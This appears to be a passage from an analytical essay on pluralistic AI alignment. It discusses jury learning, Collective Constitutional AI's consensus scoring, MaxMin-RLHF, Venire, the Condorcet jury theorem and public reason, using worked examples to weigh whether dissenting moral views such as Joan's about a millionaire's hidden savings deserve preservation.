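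1. A model learns to predict how each rater would rate a comment that nobody has rated before. It combines the text with the rater's ID and demographic groups, much as a film recommender predicts what each viewer will like.
2. Someone sets the composition of a jury, typically with twelve seats. A seat can be for a woman, a Black liberal or a particular individual, for example.
3. The program fills the seats at random with raters who fit the description and predicts each juror's rating.
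4. It averages the twelve ratings, or takes a majority vote if the question is yes or no.
5. It repeats the draw, 100 times in their tests, and reports the outcome of the median jury along with how much the juries differed.

Taking the median limits the effect of large errors about a few jurors, but it does little about errors that affect most jurors in the same direction, such as a general pull towards common opinion.

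On new comments, jury learning's predictions missed individual ratings by an average of 0.61 points. An ordinary classifier, which gives one rating for everyone, missed by 0.90. A version given the raters' groups but not their IDs missed by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) also interpret these tests as showing that demographic information added little. Errors were also more equal between Black and White raters, at 0.65 and 0.60 with jury learning compared with 1.12 and 0.87 with the ordinary classifier.

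The method also predicted group outcomes. For 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each choose a jury of twelve by race, gender and political affiliation. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high in the 16 usable juries as in the original data, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed (46% of pairs of ratings differed, against 37% for the rest).

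But we can't attribute all of the 13.6% to the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both the jury's composition and the prediction model. Two models will classify some borderline comments differently even when they represent the same people, and raters also tend to disagree about those comments. Running a jury with the same mix of people as the original data through the same model would show how many decisions changed because of who was on the jury.

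### What extra seats can and can't do

Suppose a group makes up 15% of raters and each member condemns a certain act with probability 0.8, while everyone else condemns it with probability 0.3. In the whole pool, the expected share who condemn it is

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 37.5%.

If the group gets half the seats on a jury, the expected share is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.

The verdict has changed although nobody has changed her mind, but the change is fragile. If juries of twelve reserve six seats for the group, about 53% of them will have a majority for condemning the act and another 25% will tie. Only about 12% of juries drawn at random from the pool will have a majority for condemning it.

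Gordon and colleagues' program can also search for a counterfactual jury, one that would reverse a decision with the smallest change in composition. The group would have about two of the twelve seats if they were assigned in proportion to its size, and the expected share condemning the act would be 38%. With five seats for the group, that share would be 51%. The outcome therefore depends on three seats, which is useful to know before treating it as the jury's considered opinion.

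Most of the people who condemn the act are outside the group. These outsiders make up 25.5% of the pool, while group members who condemn the act make up 12%. Reserving seats for the group brings the outcome closer to the view of the outsiders who condemn the act, but gives those outsiders fewer seats. If Joan is one of them, a jury that represents her would need seats for people who judge concealment as she does, whatever their demographics. Jury learning allows this because it models individuals and can choose specific people for seats.

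Each juror could also be a written list of principles. An executor could apply Joan's list, Maria's list and ten others to a new dilemma and count the verdicts. Anyone who doubted a juror's vote could then read the list behind it, which isn't possible with Gordon and colleagues' neural network. But the jury's accuracy would depend on the lists, and there is little evidence that individual lists predict moral verdicts.

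### Principles that need support from every group

Designers can require every group's support rather than give a group more seats. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used such a rule to write a constitution for a chatbot. They merged principles rather than verdicts, and members of the public wrote most of the principles.

A sample of 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, such as that the AI should be kind or should not lie, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. An algorithm then divided the voters into two clusters according to their votes, with about 65% in one and 35% in the other. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

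score = (share of cluster 1 who agree) × (share of cluster 2 who agree).

With more clusters, the score is the product of all their shares. Cluster size doesn't matter, so a small cluster can lower the score as much as a large one. Suppose a population splits 80 to 20 and has to choose between two principles.

| Principle | Support in the 80% group | Support in the 20% group | Pooled support | Product |
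|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Principle A wins on pooled support because the large group likes it. Principle B wins on the product because neither group rejects it.

Huang and colleagues selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had written for its own use. The lowest score included was 0.723. A and B would both have scored well below that. To make the list, a statement with equal support in both clusters needed about 85% in each, and a statement with everyone's support in one cluster still needed 72% in the other.

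*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This is unfair in one respect, since a bare majority could not get a principle adopted. With these clusters, any principle on the list must have had the support of roughly 82% of voters or more, so a minority cluster can block the majority's principles. But the criticism is right about principles that only a minority holds, because the minority cluster cannot add them. A principle backed by 95% of the smaller cluster and 40% of the larger one would score 0.38 and fail.

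It also doesn't protect dissenters who are spread across clusters. If 10% of each cluster reject a principle, it scores 0.81 and passes easily. The same people could be on the losing side of every vote.

Requiring broad support also favours principles too general to settle hard cases. The final constitution includes principles favouring the response that is "most respectful" and the one that is "most fair and impartial". Joan and the eight raters who disagree with her about the millionaire could all accept both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it, and that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Disagreement that the vote seems to have resolved can therefore reappear when the executor applies the principles, and nobody votes on the executor's choices.

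The trained model's results are weak evidence of this. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. But its answers to opinion questions were two to three percentage points less representative of US political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion. Refusing may be the right response to a political question, but it doesn't predict how anyone would answer. The researchers did not test whether the model followed its constitution or how well it matched the judgments of participants in either cluster.

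### Helping the worst-off group

Another option is the maximin rule, which chooses whatever gives the worst-off group the best result. It comes from egalitarian ideas in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Maximin often agrees with the product rule, but not always. Suppose principle C has the support of 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one, while B has the support of 70% of each. The product rule selects C, by 0.57 to 0.49, because C's higher support in the large group makes up for its lower support in the small one. Maximin selects B, because B's lowest support is 70% and C's is 60%.

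*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers first tested a single reward model for all users. GPT-4 simulated the users, who belonged to two groups with different preferences about chatbot answers, and the researchers varied the number of users in each group.

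| Majority users for each minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy occurred as soon as the minority was outnumbered two to one. With ten majority users for each minority user, the minority's accuracy is 28 points lower than with equal groups, but the weighted average is almost the same, at 68.9% compared with 68.6%.

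Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the mismatch between a single reward model and a group's own reward model has a lower limit. This limit is higher for groups that have more distinctive preferences or make up a smaller share of the population. More data from the same mix of people would not remove it.

Their alternative has two stages:

1. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best explains her choices. It retrains every reward model on the users assigned to it, reassigns the users, and repeats until the groups settle.
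2. While training the chatbot, the algorithm repeatedly checks which group's reward model gives the current answers the lowest score, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

In other words, it looks for the chatbot that maximises

the lowest average reward in any group − β × (distance from the original chatbot),

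where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers tested this on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 judging the chatbot's answers against those of the original model. For the minorities, the maximin chatbot won 56–60% of comparisons, while a chatbot trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority won 45–46%. The majorities also did slightly better with maximin in all three pairs. The test used only 50 instructions, so small differences mean little, but the minorities gained at least ten percentage points in every pair.

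These results probably make the compromise look easier than it would be for moral verdicts. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. An act can't be both wrong and acceptable. In the earlier example of the 15% group, the two possible verdicts would have this much support:

| Verdict | Support in the 15% group | Support among the others | Overall support |
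|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Acceptable | 20% | 70% | 62.5% |

Maximin chooses "wrong" because that verdict has 30% support in the group that favors it least, while the alternative has only 20% in its least favorable group. The product rule also chooses "wrong", by 0.24 to 0.14. Both rules protect the smaller group by choosing a verdict that 62.5% of people reject. Whether that is fair depends on what is at stake for each group, which the percentages don't measure.

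Maximin also depends heavily on how consistent the groups are. If one cluster contains people who answered at random, about half of them will agree with any verdict. Once every other group is above 50%, this cluster has the lowest agreement, and no verdict can raise it. Maximin then ranks a verdict that 90% of the other raters accept no higher than one that 60% accept. Repeated questions would help here too, because they would identify the cluster before anyone tried to satisfy it.

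### Reporting the spread of verdicts

If random choice were allowed in the last example, the maximin solution would be a coin toss, because each side would then get its preferred verdict half the time. This would be an odd way to settle a moral question, but it suggests that a single verdict may be the wrong kind of answer. A system could instead report that about 37% of people would condemn the act and 63% would not.

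Reporting the right percentage is important because jury learning produces two: the share of jurors who support a verdict and the share of juries that reach it. With large enough juries drawn from the whole pool, nearly every jury would find the act acceptable, even though more than a third of its members disagreed. "99% of juries found this acceptable" describes how stable the outcome is, but most readers would probably take it to mean that hardly anyone dissents.

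Gordon and colleagues object that even an accurate split is not enough for someone who has to act on it, because it doesn't show who disagrees or why. So their program displays each juror's predicted vote, background and past ratings, and shows where she stands among other members of her group. For moral verdicts, a short statement of the reasons on each side would help more. For example, adding "mostly because they think partners owe each other the truth about money" to "two in ten blame the writer" would let the reader know what Joan thinks.

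A forum has to either remove a comment or leave it up, though. Koshy and colleagues' system, Venire, predicts how each moderator of a Reddit community would vote on a comment. If the moderators seem likely to disagree, it recommends that several of them vote instead of leaving the decision to one. In the version with strict voting, moderators can't see how the others voted until they have voted themselves.

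In simulations on toxicity ratings, sending a third of the comments to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending them all. On a smaller dataset, where paid raters enforced a real rule from a debating forum, Venire had to send 60%. One advantage of Venire over a simulated jury is that moderators cast their own votes, so they can contradict wrong predictions about them. But the majority still decides, so a moderator who is always outvoted is heard without changing the result.

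### Who chooses the jury?

All these methods require someone to decide whose judgments count and how much. With jury learning, whoever builds or runs the system usually decides. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a company could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries, which they compare to the US courtroom practice of challenging the improper removal of a juror.

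Publication alone may not prevent abuse, because the program makes it easy to work backwards from a verdict. An operator who wants the act in the earlier example condemned can try giving the group four seats, see that this isn't enough, and settle on five. It would be safer to fix the composition before anyone sees how it affects the cases in question, and to record the reasons for it.

Of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study, 13 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. Seven thought a group's say should depend on its relevant experience. Experience is a good reason for extra seats when the question is whether a comment would hurt deaf people. It is harder to apply to the millionaire, because people who have kept savings from a partner and people whose partners kept savings from them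 both have relevant experience and may well disagree.

Voting on principles involves similar choices, though they are less visible. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter produced more unusable answers. They removed some statements as irrelevant and wrote 21 of their own to start the discussion. They also chose how many ideas to keep, and acknowledge that there was no correct threshold.

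The number of clusters can determine which principles are kept. A principle with 90% support in every cluster scores 0.81 with two clusters, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. With a fixed cut-off of 0.723, it would pass with three clusters and fail with four, even if the votes were the same.

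## Which dissenting moral views should a system preserve?

Someone can predict that Joan will blame the millionaire without agreeing with her. For researchers, preserving her view can mean keeping her verdicts on file and trying to predict new ones. For developers, it can mean having a chatbot mention her view as one that some people hold, having the chatbot recommend the view, or using the view to decide what happens to someone's post.

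These uses need different justifications because they affect other people to different degrees. Deciding the millionaire case Joan's way overrules the eight raters who disagree with her, while keeping her twenty verdicts in a dataset leaves them no worse off.

The complaint that majority labels erase minorities is mainly about records and predictions. Munir and colleagues argue that treating disagreement as noise leads to "epistemic erasure", and they call it a governance choice, not just a technical limitation. A forum that records Joan's objection, predicts it correctly and still follows the majority has overruled her without erasing her. She can ask for its reasons or appeal. If the forum keeps only the majority label, nobody who looks at the data later will know she objected.

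### Why keep a view that most people reject?

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for preserving dissenting views in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that if everyone but one person shared an opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. The unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, Mill thought, people who never have to defend the accepted opinion come to hold it as a prejudice and no longer understand what it means. Joan might be wrong to blame the millionaire but right that the secrecy damaged the couple's trust. If she is wrong about both, the other eight still have to work out why savings should be private in order to answer her.

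Mill was writing about people who use law or social pressure to stop others from speaking. A researcher who drops Joan's label doesn't silence her, since she can still post her opinion wherever she likes. The comparison with Mill becomes stronger if millions of people take moral advice from a few chatbots, because a view missing from the chatbots' answers would reach far fewer people. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, calls this kind of risk "alignment-induced consensus".

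Another part of Mill's argument applies even to a small dataset. He thought human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes, which requires that they hear contrary facts and arguments. A majority label alone contains no objections, so a researcher who later suspects that the majority was wrong has nothing to check. Mill also accepted that people must act on opinions that may be false, and he thought that everyone's freedom to contradict an opinion is what justifies acting on it. His argument therefore supports keeping Joan's objection while following the majority for now.

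Dissenters may also know something that other raters don't. Davani and colleagues describe research on aggression in gang-related tweets, where raters from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and gave different labels from graduate students. Few such raters work on general crowdwork platforms, so they tend to be outvoted. The raters were judging aggression rather than morality, but whether an act was wrong often depends on how much it hurt someone. Experience can also bias people. For example, someone who has hidden savings from a partner may be inclined to excuse the millionaire.

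Joan may have a claim to representation even if she is wrong and has no special knowledge. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle* that developers need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes. Joan's claim is strongest against a system with power over her, such as one that can delete her posts, and much weaker against a research dataset. Her claim is to a fair hearing, which may still end in a decision against her.

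In separate work, Gabriel argues that justice requires some AI systems to give particular attention to their effects on the worst-off members of society. This differs from protecting dissenters, since poor people may agree with the majority and some dissenters may be rich.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best argument for trusting the pool is that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. His theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability of choosing it, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches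 100%.

With 11 raters, the majority is right if at least six of them are, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of 11. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 raters, it is right about 98% of the time.

The same assumptions allow us to interpret a particular split. Suppose ten such raters divide eight to two, and nothing else favours either answer. The odds that the eight are right are

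(0.6/0.4)⁸⁻² ≈ 11.4 to 1,

or a probability of about 92%.

This is a serious argument against giving Joan's verdict equal standing. If the other raters are as competent as she is and reached their verdicts separately, the split is evidence that she has made a moral mistake. Her consistency does not weaken this evidence, because a person can make the same mistake every time. A developer who needs one answer would also do much better to follow the majority than any single rater's principles, which would be right only 60% of the time.

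*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, quotes another argument that favours the pool. According to this argument, developers in practice use human feedback to train systems to meet standards suited to the context, such as what makes a summary accurate, rather than to match any one person's preferences. If so, a rater who departs from the standard has often just applied it badly, and outvoting her suppresses no value. This is plausible for many ratings of chatbot answers, but less so for the millionaire, because the forum asked people for their own moral verdicts.

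### When the majority is less reliable

Real raters are unlikely to make fully independent errors. People who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they share a culture or have seen the same misleading evidence. For example, everyone who judges a post on r/AmItheAsshole reads the writer's side of the story. Munir and colleagues describe a newer source of shared error. Many labelling projects now ask workers to check machine-suggested labels, and workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. If eleven workers accept the same suggestion for this reason, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the suggestion alone.

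Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of cases, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where something misleads them all. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With shared errors, no number of raters can raise the majority's accuracy above 75%, because the majority of a larger pool still gets the misleading cases wrong. The misleading cases can't be identified by the size of the majority, since raters divide about 70 to 30 on both kinds of case. If ten raters split eight to two, the probability that the eight are right is about 75%, compared with 92% if errors were independent. In a thousand such cases, the dissenters would be right about 250 times instead of about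 80. Even 80 is a good reason to record dissent, since doing so takes little effort.

When people are worse than chance on some type of question, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. Moral history gives some reason to worry about this. Mill pointed out that most eminent people of every past generation approved of things that nobody would now defend.

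A vote can also waste one person's knowledge. If a rater with direct experience is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 79% of the time, so the experienced rater would do better alone. But it is hard to know which rater that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher David Estlund's argument that nobody can identify the most competent judges beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. This supports including Joan, but also counting her vote equally with the others.

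Finally, the theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. A moral standard that a society had already constructed would be enough, so the theorem doesn't require moral realism. But perhaps neither realist moral facts nor a constructed standard settles what the millionaire owed their partner, and several views are equally defensible. In that case, the vote shows only which view is most common. The theorem also doesn't establish how well the pool predicts Joan. Even a majority that was right about morality 98% of the time would mispredict her whenever it was right and she was wrong.

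### Prejudiced and careless dissent

Some minority views don't deserve a place in a system's advice or decisions. Suppose one rater in ten thinks a husband may hit his wife for disobeying him. A chatbot that presented this as one side of a debate would make it look respectable and harm women in violent marriages. Ruth, whose dissent comes from carelessness, has no minority view to preserve. Majority voting usually removes both kinds of verdict with little effort. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whose morality is acceptable, which matters because whoever had that power could abuse it.

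Voting removes prejudice only when the prejudiced are outnumbered. If seven raters in ten approved of hitting disobedient wives, a majority vote would keep their verdict and discard the objections. A system also can't distinguish Joan from Ruth by taking a vote, but it can by using repeated cases.

It is better to screen for consistency and reasons than for agreement. Munir and colleagues describe methods that use raters' written explanations to separate genuine consensus from low-effort answers, so raters in the majority can fail too. A researcher could ask Joan why she blames the millionaire, then check whether she applies the same reason when the poorer partner is the one with a secret. This screening is biased towards articulate people. Someone with sound moral judgment may explain it badly, so a poor explanation is a reason to ask again before discarding the verdict.

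Consistency and reasons aren't enough to make a view acceptable, since the rater who defends hitting wives may give the same reasons every time. The argument for excluding his view from a chatbot's advice is that following it would injure people who have done nothing to forfeit protection. That argument would hold equally well if 90% of raters agreed with him. *Justice After Identity* describes the task as "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm", and counting how many people hold a view helps little with that.

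The same problem arises for steerable pluralism, which *Positive Alignment* describes as letting users or deployers choose between value perspectives within safe boundaries, because someone has to set those boundaries. Mill warned that people who suppress an opinion as harmful assume their own infallibility just as much as those who suppress it as false. He also thought that people with unpopular opinions are especially vulnerable to being called immoral. Developers should therefore publish the boundaries with their reasons, and let people whose views are excluded argue against them. An excluded view can still stay in the research data. For example, a charity that helps abused women may need to know how many people would blame the victim.

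### Public reason

If most people's approval doesn't give shared principles authority over Joan, public reason might. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, it requires that rules be justifiable to everyone they are meant to govern. This is different from requiring that everyone consent to the rules or that the rules be true. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls proposed that citizens debating fundamental political questions should appeal to what is politically reasonable instead of their full doctrines of truth or right.

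For Rawls, rules must be justifiable only to people who are "reasonable" in a technical sense. Such people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why careful people disagree, such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different life experiences. A racist's objection would not defeat a rule against discrimination even if racists were a majority. By the same standard, a reasonable objection counts however few people share it.

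Joan could easily be reasonable in this sense, because she and the other eight differ over how much weight honesty and privacy deserve. Neither side could then justify a binding rule about savings just by appealing to its own view of marriage. They might still agree on how a chatbot should answer questions about savings. Joan could accept a rule that the chatbot explain both views because users would hear the case for honesty, and the others could accept it because couples would stay free to choose. Theorists disagree about whether this kind of agreement is enough to justify a rule. Convergence accounts allow people to accept a rule for entirely different reasons, whereas consensus accounts require reasons that everyone can recognise as valid.

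The standard in public reason is what people could reasonably accept, so a vote is at most evidence of that. Huang and colleagues instead based their constitution on how many people in each cluster agreed.

Critics object that the idea depends too heavily on the definition of a reasonable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a loose definition may let prejudiced people block rules against discrimination, while a strict one may exclude most real people and let the philosopher's own moral views decide the outcome. Critics also object that reasons everyone can share may support several answers or none. This is probably true of the millionaire's case, since honesty and privacy are both reasonable concerns and public reason gives no obvious way to rank them.

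Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, though the philosopher Gerald Gaus extended it to social morality as a whole. Public reason therefore seems more useful for deciding which rules a powerful system may enforce than whether the millionaire was at fault.

### What individual principles cost

To preserve Joan's views, a system has to store information about them. Her list of principles could reveal her religion, or suggest to her partner that she has been deceived before. An employer could use it to avoid hiring her, and a fraudster could use it to choose the appeal most likely to persuade her. Mistakes in the list are harmful too. If it predicts her verdicts correctly 74% of the time, a reader who treats it as a record of her beliefs will be wrong about her in about one case in four.

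Removing names protects dissenters least, because their records are the most distinctive. Suppose each of twenty cases splits eight to two and people's verdicts are independent. Maria's record, with one dissenting verdict, has a probability of

0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 350.

Joan's record, with eight, has a probability of

0.8¹² × 0.2⁸ ≈ 1 in 5.7 million.

The real difference would be smaller, because people who think like Joan dissent on many of the same cases. But anyone who knew a few of her opinions could still identify her far more easily than they could identify Maria. This conflicts with the earlier recommendation that researchers publish every rater's labels. Dong and colleagues note that some collections of Reddit and Twitter posts already can't be released for privacy reasons. Giving researchers controlled access would reduce the risk, and a personal assistant could keep the list on Joan's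 own device, where she could correct or delete it.

Group principles need less information about each person, but they make stereotyping more likely. *Positive Alignment* describes models that generate opinions to match a user's demographic background. If Joan is an older churchgoer, such a model may assign her views on divorce that she has never held. Munir and colleagues criticise labelling projects for reducing people's identities to binary or coarse racial categories, and principles extracted from those categories will have the same fault. Individual principles are less crude, but they can still misrepresent a person by reducing her to her past verdicts. Joan may change her mind about secrets after her sister has to hide money from a violent husband, while the system continues to predict from principles based on her earlier verdicts.

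Personalisation could also make people more certain of what they already believe. An assistant that judged every quarrel by Joan's principles would keep telling her she was right. Here Mill's argument counts against personalisation. He complained that people trust "the world" when they really mean their own party, sect or class, and an assistant that only repeated Joan's principles would expose her to even fewer views. It would preserve her dissent, but she would lose the chance to find out that it was mistaken.

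This is an objection to using Joan's principles to advise her, not to using them to predict her verdicts. An adviser that knows her principles still need not flatter her. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models can compare principles, generate counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments. An assistant could use Joan's list to find the case that best challenges it, such as a woman who hides savings so that she can leave an abusive partner.

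Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can lower scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. However, they tested retrained reward models, and an executor can read Joan's list without being retrained.

Individual principles can't settle a dispute between people who hold different ones, so people need a common rule when one person's conduct affects another. Suppose Joan and her partner each ask a personalised assistant whether he should have told her about his savings. Hers answers yes and his answers no, and they return to the quarrel more confident. Judging people's conduct by their own principles would be worse, because a man who believes he may hit his wife would be judged innocent.

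A common rule can cover a single community rather than everyone in the world. *Positive Alignment* describes Modular Pluralism, a design that connects a general language model to small models of particular communities and lets developers add communities without retraining the general model. A religious forum could then apply stricter rules about honesty than a forum for financial advice. But Joan might be in the minority in both, and choosing who speaks for a community raises the same problems as choosing a jury.

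When a common rule goes against Joan, the forum can still publish the split and the main reasons on each side, and set a date to review the rule. If the eight later learn something that changes their minds, such as how often hidden savings leave a partner unable to pay the rent, they will have her objection on record to reconsider.
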